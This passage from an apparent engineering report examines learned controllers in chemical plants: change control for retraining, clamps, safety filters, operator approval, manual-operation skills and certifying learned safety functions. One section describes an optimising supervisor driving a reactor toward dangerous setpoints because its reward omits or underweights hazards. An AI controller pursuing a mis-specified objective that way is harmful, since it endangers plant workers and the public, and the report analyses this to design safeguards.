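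Retraining can easily have such an effect. The hazard analysis assumed a certain number of dangerous excursions a year, and new weights may produce more of them or start them from a higher temperature. Leaving the SIS hardware unchanged doesn't justify skipping the review, because the owner needs the review to find out whether the existing SIS is still sufficient. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* makes the same point about safety systems, and criticises engineers who assess only the changes they already believe matter.

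Where the US rule covers the process, it applies to the supervisor more directly because it is not limited to safety systems. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* list "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. Under these guidelines, operators may adjust temperature, pressure and flow within established limits without a review, but need one to go outside them.

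On the reactor, those texts would probably apply as follows:

| Event | IEC 61511 (2016) | US rule, if it covers the process |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor moves the setpoint from 78 to 81 °C, within its approved range | No review | No review |
| The owner raises the top of that range from 82 to 85 °C | Check the effect on the SIS | Review |
| The owner retrains the supervisor and keeps the range | Check the effect on the SIS | Review |
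| The owner switches to a different feedstock | Check the effect on the SIS | Review |
| The cooling jacket fouls | No review | No review |

The third row is an interpretation, because neither IEC nor OSHA mentions retraining in these passages. Retraining is much closer to a program revision than to normal operation, because it can change thousands of weights and affect setpoints in conditions that the new data did not include. A vendor could argue that the owner approved a program that learns, so each new set of weights is normal operation. Conventional practice gives this argument some support, since many predictive controllers correct their forecasts at every step by the latest error and nobody files a change request each time. But that correction changes one number in a known way.

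The last row shows a weakness in change control. Jacket fouling can make a frozen supervisor dangerous without anyone approving a change, yet the owner needs approval to correct the supervisor. IEC requires owners to investigate the causes of demands on the SIS, but on the reactor a demand means that the temperature has already reached 100 °C, so drift monitoring has to detect the problem before then.

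A new feedstock or catalyst goes through review under OSHA's guidelines. The simplest improvement would be to add a question to the review form about which learned models depend on what is being changed.

### Frequent updates or a frozen model

The argument for frequent updates is that the plant will keep changing even if the model doesn't. After the feed change, Rebello and colleagues retrained their network on 43 local samples, and the next operating point brought the purity back to 90.3%, just above the limit. Delay is also a problem because, as *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model keeps making predictions on changed data until its replacement is ready.

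Collecting new data can be disruptive. The 43 samples came from 45 simulated runs of up to 40 cycles each, with operating settings shifted by up to 40%. At about 13 minutes per cycle, doing these runs one after another on a real unit could take up to 16 days. OSHA's guidelines list experimentation as a possible change in process technology, so the data collection might need its own review.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues for freezing a validated model because changing its parameters invalidates its certification and may break something that used to work. For the reactor, demonstrating fewer than 0.2 dangerous excursions a year with 95% confidence took 15 years without an excursion. If the owner retrains the model every month, each version runs for only a month, and even a version that averages one dangerous excursion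 a year has a 92% chance of causing none in that time.

The owner could also count the earlier months if the new version behaved much like the old one, but retraining makes that uncertain. Networks can lose what they learned from older data when they train on newer data. A supervisor retrained each spring on the previous three months of data could enter summer having lost what it learned about how the reactor behaves with warm water.

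A model's error after retraining can depend on both the retraining method and the length of the data batches. Ashraf and colleagues compared three ways of updating their power-plant network. Retraining all its layers gave the largest error of the three with five-day batches (0.067, against 0.038 in the original test) and the smallest with eight-day batches (0.038).

Validation doesn't always expose a bad update. For the ageing sorbent, Rebello and colleagues first retrained the network on samples spread over the capacities the sorbent would pass through, and the average validation error was only 0.57 percentage points. But the network then recommended an operating point with a predicted purity of 95.4%, and the unit's purity ended at 88.6%, below its limit. The validation samples had the same mix of ages as the training samples, so they could not reveal the error at the end of the decline.

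Samples taken only at the final capacity worked much better, with 93.3% predicted and 92.6% achieved. On a real unit, this approach requires knowing how far the sorbent will decline and having a simulator good enough to produce data for a condition the plant has not yet reached. CISA's advice to validate in simulation has the same limitation, because a model that passes in a simulation of the current plant can still fail after the plant changes.

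The evidence favours updating a model when a test detects drift over updating it continually. In *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), a study of quality prediction in iron-ore sintering, updates after detected drift accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, and a version with only routine updates did clearly worse. An owner who retrains twice a year in response to alarms also has far fewer changes to approve than one who retrains weekly.

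### Planned changes, shadow running and rollback

An owner can reduce the work further by getting the retraining procedure approved in advance. For the reactor, the plan might fix the supervisor's inputs and setpoint range, and require every new version to pass a stored set of tests that includes warm water and a fouled jacket. If the new version's setpoint differed from the old one's by more than 2 °C in any test, the new version would go to a full review. Otherwise an authorised engineer would work through a checklist. OSHA's guidelines allow a checklist where the impact of a change is minor and well understood. Whether retraining meets that condition depends on how good the tests are, and an inspector might disagree with the owner about whether it does.

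Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) tested fixed rules of this sort in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, using data from an experimental loop built like a nuclear reactor's cooling system. The model in service forecast temperatures, pressures and flows ten seconds ahead while candidate replacements trained in the background. A candidate could take over only if it reduced the average error without making the largest errors worse. The rules also imposed waiting periods between updates.

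| Method | Average forecast error | Share of forecasts above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background training | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Updates under fixed rules | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Background training, fixed rules and review by language-model agents | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The last method clearly beat the frozen model. Its advantage over the fixed rules alone is uncertain, because there were only two test sequences and the ranges overlapped. Its average error on the old training data also fell, from 2.91 to 1.96, although some individual measurements got worse. Training on old records alongside new ones probably helped it stay accurate under the original conditions.

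Shadow running, in which a new version receives live readings but its outputs aren't used, suits such a forecaster well. Its forecasts don't affect the plant, so engineers can compare each one with what happened. The comparison is weaker for the reactor's supervisor. If the old version sets 80 °C and the new one would have set 83 °C, the records don't show how the reactor would have behaved at 83 °C. Shadow running can show that the two versions disagree, but engineers need a simulation or a cautious trial to find out which is right.

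If the owner then runs a trial, OSHA's advice on temporary changes applies. According to the guidelines, such changes have caused a number of catastrophes and need a time limit so that they do not become permanent unnoticed. The procedure should also ensure that equipment is returned to its original condition afterwards.

For a learned supervisor, that means keeping the old weights so that an operator can restore them. But rollback restores only the program, so if the owner retrained because the jacket had fouled, going back to the old version would bring back the original problem. In that case, a fixed, conservative setpoint under conventional control is a safer fallback.

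Zong and colleagues avoid retraining by freezing the original model and adding a limited correction, which shrinks to zero when the evidence is poor. The system combines measurements with a language model's assessment of what has changed, based on maintenance records and shift logs. In tests on a mineral thickener and a simulated penicillin fermentation, the method cut the average error by more than 20% under several major shifts. On the reactor, a correction capped at 1 °C would be much easier to review than a new network, because the hazard team could work out the consequences of the full 1 °C in either direction.

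Fouling may not require the owner to change the model. The alarm in week 13 leaves 17 weeks to clean the jacket, and cleaning it returns the reactor to the conditions in which engineers tested the supervisor.

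## Unsafe setpoints, automatic limits and human approval

The supervisor can choose a dangerous setpoint even with a clean jacket and an up-to-date model. The model only predicts what will happen at each setpoint. The supervisor chooses among them based on its objective, which is the score its developers programmed it to maximise, and the limits they specified.

### How an accurate model chooses a bad setpoint

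Suppose that raising the reactor's setpoint from 80 to 84 °C earns 5 points a day in extra product but causes a runaway on one day in 10,000. If the developers have set the penalty for a runaway at 1,000 points, the expected loss is 0.1 points a day, so the program gains 4.9 points a day by choosing 84 °C. Its predictions are correct and it is doing what the developers asked. The penalty would have to exceed 50,000 points to make 80 °C the better choice. If the program trains on 5,000 simulated days at 84 °C, there is a 61% chance that no runaway occurs, in which case the size of the penalty has no effect on what it learns.

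Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology calls the design of this reward the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building knowledge of process control into the reward. His comments appear in an announcement by Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, that a chemical plant had adopted the company's learned controller.

A larger penalty doesn't help if the hazard is missing from the objective. Suppose the owner also rewards the supervisor for saving cooling water. On a day with a low production target, 60 °C looks like a good choice, because the reaction releases heat at a quarter of its usual rate. The temperature stays far below every limit while unreacted feed builds up in the vessel. To prevent this, the developers need a separate limit on unreacted feed. An engineer can estimate the amount of unreacted feed by comparing the feed added with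 the heat the cooling water has removed.

Optimisation also tends to keep a plant close to its limits. Each extra degree speeds up the reaction by about 7%, so a supervisory program that maximises output and has a limit of 85 °C will usually choose 85 °C. If the real temperature varies around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 1 °C, it will exceed that limit half the time. A setpoint of 82 °C would reduce this to about 0.1% of the time, but the reaction would be 19% slower. The program will leave no such margin unless its developers require one.

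Settings that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the supervisor sets both the temperature and the feed rate. The heat released rises in proportion to the feed, and a fully open valve gives twice the usual cooling. The owner allows temperature setpoints up to 85 °C, feed up to 50% above normal and cooling water up to 25 °C.

| Setpoint | Feed | Cooling water | Cooling needed (usual = 1) |
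|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | Normal | 20 °C | 1.00 |
| 85 °C | Normal | 20 °C | 1.31 |
| 80 °C | +50% | 20 °C | 1.50 |
| 80 °C | Normal | 25 °C | 1.09 |
| 85 °C | Normal | 25 °C | 1.41 |
| 80 °C | +50% | 25 °C | 1.64 |
| 85 °C | +50% | 20 °C | 1.96 |
| 85 °C | +50% | 25 °C | 2.12 |

The valve can cope with any two of the extremes but not all three, and the seventh row leaves only 2% in reserve. Separate limits on temperature, feed and water allow the last row, but a single limit on the calculated cooling demand, set at 1.7 times the usual amount, would exclude the last two rows.

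### Learned controllers in working plants

Yokogawa (2022) announced that its reinforcement-learning program had controlled part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 consecutive days. The plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The program controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves there about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not achieved.

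*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the safeguards used there. It is Control Global's report on a 2026 conference, and Yokogawa sponsored both the conference and the coverage. Engineers trained the program on a simulator built from plant data and reviewed its actions. Operators then spent six months reading its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. The program began moving the valves itself only after that period, within limits that engineers had written as rules. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic actions that block or stop equipment) stayed active, and operators could switch the program off.

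The companies report that nobody had to take over during the 35 days, in January and February 2022, and that the column made no off-specification product. They also report that over the following year, when the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa's baseline is the steam operators previously used to maintain the liquid level on this column, so the figure does not show the saving for the whole plant or against a better conventional controller. Yokogawa also says the program improved safety because operators no longer make manual inputs that they could get wrong.

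Sakura reported in 2026 that the program had run for more than four years without model-related problems. This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real process for a long time, but limited evidence that it is safe. If the report means that there were no dangerous excursions in four years, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 0.75 a year, and the reactor's existing safeguards could tolerate only 0.2. Control Global does not report how often the rule-based limits overrode the program. That count would be a better early sign of trouble than the absence of accidents.

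A larger deployment followed in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated programs directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, using the same algorithm as at ENEOS. In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then regenerates the solution. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the programs on a simulator, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases.

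Cook (2025) reports that the plant has since used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. These appear to be the companies' own figures. The constraints matter because using less amine and steam generally leaves more hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, in the product. A program rewarded for saving them will therefore push toward the highest hydrogen sulphide concentration its limits allow.

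Hydrocarbon Engineering also reports that Yokogawa connected the programs to its CENTUM VP control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. CENTUM VP is a production control system, so limits and alarms inside it would belong to the BPCS, even if trade articles call them safety functions. They can keep a bad command from reaching a valve, but they don't replace a separate SIS.

### Clamps, rate limits and fallback

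The simplest automatic limit is a clamp, which replaces any setpoint outside a fixed range with the nearest allowed value. On the reactor, the clamp has a larger effect than one would expect from the difference between the requested and allowed temperatures, because of how the ordinary control loop responds to a high setpoint.

Suppose the cooling valve is normally half open and the loop opens it by another 10 percentage points for each degree above the setpoint. If the supervisor changes the setpoint to 95 °C while the vessel is at 80 °C, the formula gives 50 + 10 × (80 − 95) = −100, so the valve shuts and stays shut until the vessel reaches 90 °C. Suppose also that the reaction's usual heat would warm the uncooled contents by 1 °C a minute, and that unreacted feed does not run out. The vessel then passes 90 °C after about seven minutes and 100 °C about six minutes later. By then the valve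 is fully open, but the reaction releases heat faster than the water can remove it.

With a clamp at 85 °C, the valve also shuts at first but begins to reopen as soon as the temperature rises. The vessel levels off at about 87.5 °C, below the alarm temperature. It settles above 85 °C because this simple loop opens the valve past halfway only when the vessel is hotter than the setpoint. Industrial loops usually add a term that removes this offset.

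The clamp should be part of the conventional controller, not the learned program, so that retraining cannot change it. The owner should also log every time the clamp changes a setpoint. If the supervisor outputs a setpoint of 95 °C every afternoon and the clamp lowers it to 85 °C, the temperature chart looks normal even though something is wrong with the model or the objective.

A rate limit restricts how fast the setpoint may move. At 0.5 °C every five minutes, a rise from 80 to 85 °C takes 50 minutes, which gives other safeguards time to act. Without a clamp, however, the setpoint can still reach 95 °C, only later. The same rate limit would also make the supervisor take 50 minutes to return from 85 to 80 °C when the cooling water suddenly warms, so it is better to allow faster moves downward than upward.

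Owners can easily overlook the loss of the supervisor's signal as a trigger for fallback to a conventional controller. If the supervisor's computer freezes, its last setpoint stays in the loop, and to an operator the supervisor appears to be holding it steady. The conventional controller should therefore check for a fresh signal and return to 80 °C if none has arrived for about 15 minutes.

The fallback deserves as much attention as the trigger. ENEOS Materials can return its column to conventional operation, but that meant people adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. After four years, some operators may have little recent practice at it.

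### A safety filter, step by step

A clamp applies the same limit whatever the plant is doing. A safety filter instead uses a model of the plant to predict the result of each command, and alters only the commands that would take the plant toward danger too quickly. A common rule is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now),

where h measures the distance to the danger limit and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The plant may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining distance in one step.

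For the reactor, let h be 90 °C minus the temperature and let γ be 0.5. At 84 °C, h is 6, so it must be at least 3 at the next step, which means the next temperature may not exceed 87 °C. Suppose the supervisor requests 20% more feed, and the filter's model predicts a rise of 0.25 °C for each extra 1%. The predicted temperature is 89 °C, so the filter cuts the increase to 12%, for which the prediction is exactly 87 °C. A request for 8% would pass unchanged.

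If the jacket has fouled and each 1% increase in feed actually adds 0.5 °C, the approved 12% increase raises the temperature by 6 °C. The reactor reaches 90 °C in a single step, even though the filter worked as designed.

Smaller errors also matter if they persist. The table shows the temperature when the supervisor always pushes as hard as the filter allows and the real temperature after each step either matches the model's prediction or is 1 °C higher.

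| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, model correct | 84 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 90 |
| γ = 0.5, model 1 °C low | 84 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 92 |
| γ = 0.2, model correct | 84 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 90 |
| γ = 0.2, model 1 °C low | 84 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 95 |

If the model underestimates the temperature by δ at every step, the distance follows h(next) = (1 − γ) × h(now) − δ. It stops changing when h = −δ/γ, which leaves the temperature δ/γ above the limit. A smaller γ therefore does worse in the long run, although it is more cautious. It makes the plant approach the limit slowly, but it also slows the return once the temperature is over the limit. The rule then requires the temperature to lose only a fifth of the excess at each step, and the model's error adds back more than that until the temperature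 reaches 95 °C.

The difference between 92 and 95 °C matters on this reactor because, with normal feed and cooling water at 20 °C, even a fully open cooling valve cannot hold the vessel's temperature steady once it passes about 93 °C. Above that point no cooling command satisfies the rule, so the engineers have to decide in advance what the filter should do when no cooling command is permitted. Cutting the feed is the obvious choice.

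A developer can add a margin for model error by requiring the predicted temperature to be, say, 1 °C lower than the rule requires. This works as long as the error is no larger than the margin. With the fouled jacket, the filter would allow 8% more feed instead of 12%, and the temperature would reach 88 °C instead of 90 °C, which is still above the permitted 87 °C.

Filters are still useful. In the nuclear-reactor simulations, a safety mechanism reduced the learned networks' violations to the level of the controller they imitated.

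The filter also usually relies on the same sensor as the rest of the control system. If that sensor reads 3 °C low, a filter that holds the reading at 90 °C holds the vessel at 93 °C. The SIS avoids these weaknesses because it has its own sensor and makes no predictions. It acts at 100 °C whether the cause is a bad objective, a fouled jacket or a filter with a wrong model. The filter reduces how often the SIS has to act, but it belongs to the BPCS, so IEC's cap on the risk reduction an owner may claim for ordinary control applies to it.

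### How long an operator has

Under the joint guidance, people still have a role in safety when automatic limits are in place. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They also acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that with active AI "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

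LOPA teams normally assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten (a PFD of 0.1). They can assume this only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed and the operator has a written instruction, a means of acting on it, and enough time. A common rule of thumb requires at least ten minutes for a response from the control room, and longer if someone has to walk to a valve.

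With the setpoint at 95 °C, the reactor takes about six minutes to go from the alarm at 90 °C to the trip at 100 °C. If the operator takes a minute to notice the alarm, four to work out the cause and one to cut the feed, the SIS has already acted. A careful LOPA team would therefore give the alarm no credit in this scenario. The owner could instead use the one permitted BPCS layer for an automatic feed cut at 95 °C, provided the feed cut shared no sensor or valve with the loop the supervisor had misdirected.

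Lowering the alarm to 85 °C would lengthen the interval to about nine minutes, still short of ten. Because 85 °C is within the supervisor's permitted operating range for the reactor, the alarm would also often sound unnecessarily, adding to the alarm load that CISA's table of risks includes.

The clamp helps more than an earlier alarm because it keeps the supervisor from causing the fast excursion. The operator then has only slower problems to handle, such as fouling, and has weeks to act on them. Responding to alarms works far better in a plant that changes over half an hour, such as a large water tank that is slowly overfilling, than in a reactor that can double its heat release in minutes.

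### Approving setpoints in advance

If an operator must approve each setpoint before it takes effect, the operator does not have to correct an unsafe one while the process is already responding to it. But this can require many decisions. A supervisor that recommends a setpoint every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day, and checking them at 30 seconds each takes 2.4 hours.

Nearly all of the recommendations will be safe. If the supervisor makes one dangerous recommendation every two years, that is about one in 210,000. With five crews sharing the shifts, each crew would see one every ten years on average. Operators are unlikely to still be examining each setpoint properly by then. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI reduces human oversight and awareness of the plant's condition, but does not quantify the effect.

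Operators also tend to have the same information as the program. If the cooling-water sensor reads 8 °C low, the recommendation of 84 °C looks reasonable to the operator because the screen shows the water as colder than it is. An operator would notice a recommendation of 95 °C, but a clamp can reject that without depending on anyone's attention. Human approval adds most when the person knows something that no instrument measures, for example that the maintenance crew found heavy deposits in the jacket yesterday. This is why CISA's advice to check outputs against other evidence is useful.

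The six months of human review at ENEOS were a sensible step, but they could test only part of the program's behaviour. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would have seen about 17,500. If such a program made a dangerous recommendation once every two years on average, the chance of one appearing in six months would be only 22%. Sakura said that the review reduced the risk and helped operators to trust the model, but they would most likely have come to trust a program with a rare, serious fault as well.

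It makes more sense to ask for approval rarely, and only for important decisions. CISA leans this way when it suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or changes of state to trigger human intervention. The reactor's owner might let the supervisor choose any temperature between 78 and 82 °C and require approval for anything hotter. If requests came twice a week, the operator would have time to check the maintenance log and compare the temperature with the SIS sensor's reading. The operator could also estimate the remaining cooling capacity before seeing the program's answer, which would make it harder to simply accept that answer.

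The owner can test human approval on a training simulator. An instructor could mix wrong recommendations with good ones and count how many of the wrong ones operators approve. If they approved four out of 20, approval would be failing about a fifth of the time, twice the rate normally assumed for alarm response in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The failure rate in real operation might be even higher, because people in a test are looking for mistakes.

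### Whether people could still run the plant

CISA lists the loss of manual skills as a risk of depending on AI, and argues that keeping humans involved in decisions maintains their training. However, approving an AI's setpoints does not prepare operators well to run a plant without it. An operator of the ENEOS column used to make up to 48 rounds of valve adjustments in a 12-hour shift, but under automatic control may make none for months.

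A survey by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training, is now the evidence usually cited on manual operation. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports that an industry coalition used the survey to urge more attention to resilience. According to the coalition, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

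That matches the survey's result, but the other answers change its meaning. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 people whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% did not know, so at most 11% can have said they were not capable at all. A quarter of those who gave an answer other than "don't know" chose "fully capable".

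Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals and adds that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. If Hinton's description is more accurate, part of the 40% may reflect security staff who don't know what the control room can do.

The answers to such questions depend heavily on their wording. In a separate survey of water utilities, SANS found that 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems, while 39% could not or were unsure. SANS's report of that result does not mention a 48-hour condition. Running a pumping station by hand for an afternoon is much easier than running it for three days, when every shift needs enough trained people. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations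 had a written and practised plan for reduced or manual operation, which is easier to achieve than full production.

None of these figures measures how AI affects manual skill. SANS asked about cyberattacks that disable the central control system, whereas a plant that switches off a learned supervisor normally keeps its conventional loops. The loop would still hold the reactor at 80 °C, and the operators would only have to choose the setpoint. The 15% figure therefore overstates the difficulty of switching off the supervisor. It is more relevant where the learned controller replaced people directly, as at ENEOS.

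Two other results are more relevant to lost skill. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay incident response or create severe operational risk. Security leaders told SANS that only 58% of their incident exercises require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to attend, while 83% require the office IT security team.

Regular practice is the simplest remedy. If the reactor's owner switches off the supervisor for one shift a month, each of five crews practices only once every five months. Two shifts a month would halve that interval. Some of these shifts should fall in the hot season, when choosing a setpoint is hardest. The plant would lose a little output on those days, but the owner would find out whether the fallback works before needing it.

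### Anomaly detection or fixed limits

In section 4.1 of the joint guidance, CISA and its partners suggest that, as operators' processes mature, "software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection". "Setpoints" here seems to mean fixed alarm or shutdown values rather than the targets of control loops. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal operation looks like and reports deviations.

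There is a good case for this, because a detector that compares several readings might reveal a build-up of unreacted feed, which a fixed temperature limit cannot. CISA's sentence also refers only to software thresholds. An owner could reasonably read it as advice to start with simple limits on the AI's outputs and add subtler checks with experience, while leaving the trip at 100 °C unchanged.

But "shift from" suggests replacement, and CISA does not say which limits must remain or how to judge when an operator's processes are mature enough. An owner who replaced fixed limits with a detector would lose some of the limits' useful properties.

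A fixed limit can catch slow drift that a regularly updated detector misses. Suppose a detector resets its baseline each month to the previous month's average temperature and sounds an alarm when the temperature is more than 3 °C above it. If the reactor's average temperature rises by 1 °C a month from 80 °C, the detector never sounds, but the fixed alarm at 90 °C sounds in the tenth month. Applying CISA's advice to update AI models continuously with new data would give the detector this weakness.

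A technician can also test a fixed trip completely by feeding the SIS a signal equivalent to 100 °C and checking that the feed valve closes. A detector has no comparable test, because abnormal operation can take countless forms. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in ten dangerous events, an engineer would need 29 representative events, and the detector would have to catch them all. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take 299 events, again with no misses. No well-run plant has that many dangerous events, so most would have to come from a simulator, and the engineer would have to start the count again after each retraining.

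| Situation on the reactor | Fixed trip at 100 °C | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fast runaway after a bad setpoint | Acts at 100 °C | May act earlier |
| Temperature creeps up over months | Acts at 100 °C | May treat it as normal after relearning |
| Unreacted feed builds up at 60 °C | Does nothing until the vessel overheats | May detect it early |
| First run of a new product | No action if the temperature is normal | Likely false alarm |

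The two measures do different jobs, so an owner who can afford both should have both. The detector's alarm could switch the supervisor off, return the setpoint to 80 °C or call the operator to check for unreacted feed. A false alarm would then reduce production slightly. The detector should not be able to raise a clamp or delay a trip, however long it has run without a mistake.

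## Whether a learned component may perform a safety function

The fixed trip at 100 °C does not act while unreacted feed builds up at 60 °C. A network that compared the feed, the cooling and the temperature might detect the build-up and close the feed valve hours earlier, so an owner could reasonably want one inside the safety instrumented system (SIS). A failure there is more serious than a failure in a supervisor, because it removes the protection instead of creating a demand for it.

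### The AI row in the 2010 edition

Many people think IEC 61508 rules out using a learned component for a safety function. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives the usual interpretation, that the standard recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above.

The claim comes from the row "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table in Part 3, the software part of the standard. The table lists techniques for designing the architecture of safety software and rates each one at each SIL. *AI at work* (2021) says that using AI for fault correction is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the rating from SIL 2 to SIL 4 as "not recommended", but it omits the words "fault correction" and applies the rating to AI in general.

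Fault correction is a much narrower activity. For example, if the reactor's SIS temperature sensor fails, a trained program might estimate the missing temperature from the pressure and the cooling flow so that the SIS can keep working. The row discourages this for functions at SIL 2, which includes the reactor's. A network that decides when to close the feed valve isn't correcting a fault, so the row does not literally cover it. The learned supervisor falls outside Part 3 altogether, because Part 3 applies only to safety-related software.

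"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the rating is strong advice against a technique, and that anyone who uses one anyway should justify doing so. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, is favourable in places. Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

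*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses the narrower wording but attributes the rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while it runs. The table lists dynamic reconfiguration in a separate row, and a network with frozen weights does not rearrange itself while running.

A railway committee has encountered similar confusion over its table. The draft amendment described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* would add a reminder that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

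The narrow reading doesn't by itself permit the owner to use a learned component to perform a trip, however. The component would still have to satisfy the rest of Part 3, whose requirements are a far greater obstacle than the AI row.

### Why the usual software evidence fits badly

The conventional trip makes a single comparison and closes the valve if the reading exceeds 100 °C. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the line of code that implements it. Two tests, at 99 and 101 °C, run both branches of the program.

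Now suppose a network with ten inputs and one layer of 50 ReLU units makes the decision. Its code multiplies and adds numbers in a loop, so one or two readings are enough to run nearly every line, and the structural coverage called for in Part 3 soon reaches 100%. But the network's output can consist of up to 13 billion linear pieces, and each test examines only one.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, gives the fullest account of these problems. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report explains that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces the written specification, so a reviewer has no separate requirements to trace.

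A neural network's protective measures also can't be separated from one another. In ordinary safety software, engineers design the response to each hazard so that they can test it alone. If developers train the reactor's network on new examples of feed building up at 60 °C, training may change all the weights, and the network may then respond differently to a fast runaway at 95 °C, so they would have to test its response to every hazard again.

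An annex to TR 5469 goes through the tables of Part 3 row by row. Many techniques carry over, including fault trees, simulation and stress tests. Coding rules and static analysis work for the software libraries that run a network but are difficult to apply to the trained model. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole application. An owner could therefore have good conventional evidence for all the software that runs the model but very little for its weights.

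*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes dropping the link between a SIL and a fixed list of measures. The developer would instead write an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for this system are sufficient. Myklebust and colleagues also suggest using assurance cases, and compare making one to arguing in a court of law. An assurance case suits learned software better than a checklist does, but it still needs evidence to support it.

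### Counting demands without a failure

If nobody can follow a network's logic, the owner can at least count how often it works. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that the learned trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.01. A trip that failed in exactly 1% of demands would get through n demands in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The owner needs enough demands to make that result unlikely:

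0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 demands without a failure, the same number as for the anomaly detector. If the trip fails once, the requirement rises to 473. The last column below uses the 0.1 demands a year assumed for the reactor under conventional control.

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without a failure | Years on one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 |
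| 0.005 | 598 | 5,980 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 |

The third row applies to the reactor. Its safety function must have a PFD of at most 0.01 to keep ruptures below one in 100,000 years, and random failures of the sensor, electronics and valve account for 0.005 of that. This leaves about 0.005 for mistakes by the network. IEC's method excludes systematic failures like these from the PFD, but this budget includes them because either kind of failure would let the vessel rupture.

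Real demands are far too rare, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulated ones. IEC 61508 allows for this to some extent, since Part 3 lists probabilistic testing among its techniques. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, cautions that statistical evaluation of safety software is still controversial. If the simulator omits a side reaction, none of the 598 runs will test how the component responds to it.

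The count also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the learned trip misses 10% of the demands that occur in hot weeks and 0.1% of the others. If hot weeks supply 5% of demands, its PFD is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006.

This trip meets a target PFD of 0.01 and has about a one in six chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. If 40% of demands fall in hot weeks one summer, its PFD rises to about 0.04, even though the model's weights have not changed.

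TR 5469 includes a partial remedy, oversampling rare but serious events in testing. If 5% of 299 tests cover hot weeks, the owner has about 15 hot-week tests, and passing them all shows only that the trip misses fewer than 18% of hot-week demands. Passing 150 hot-week tests lowers that bound to 2%. The engineer then has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in operation, because the raw pass rate is no longer a PFD. Oversampling helps only with conditions that someone thought to include in the tests.

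Retraining also restarts the count, because the earlier tests were run on the old weights. Lundteigen describes a similar difficulty with conventional devices, where IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer use operating experience to justify simpler hardware, but a software upgrade can invalidate that experience. For this purpose, the certifier exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A fleet of 1,000 devices would accumulate those hours in 3.4 years, while a network trained for a single reactor would need about 3,400 years.

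### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

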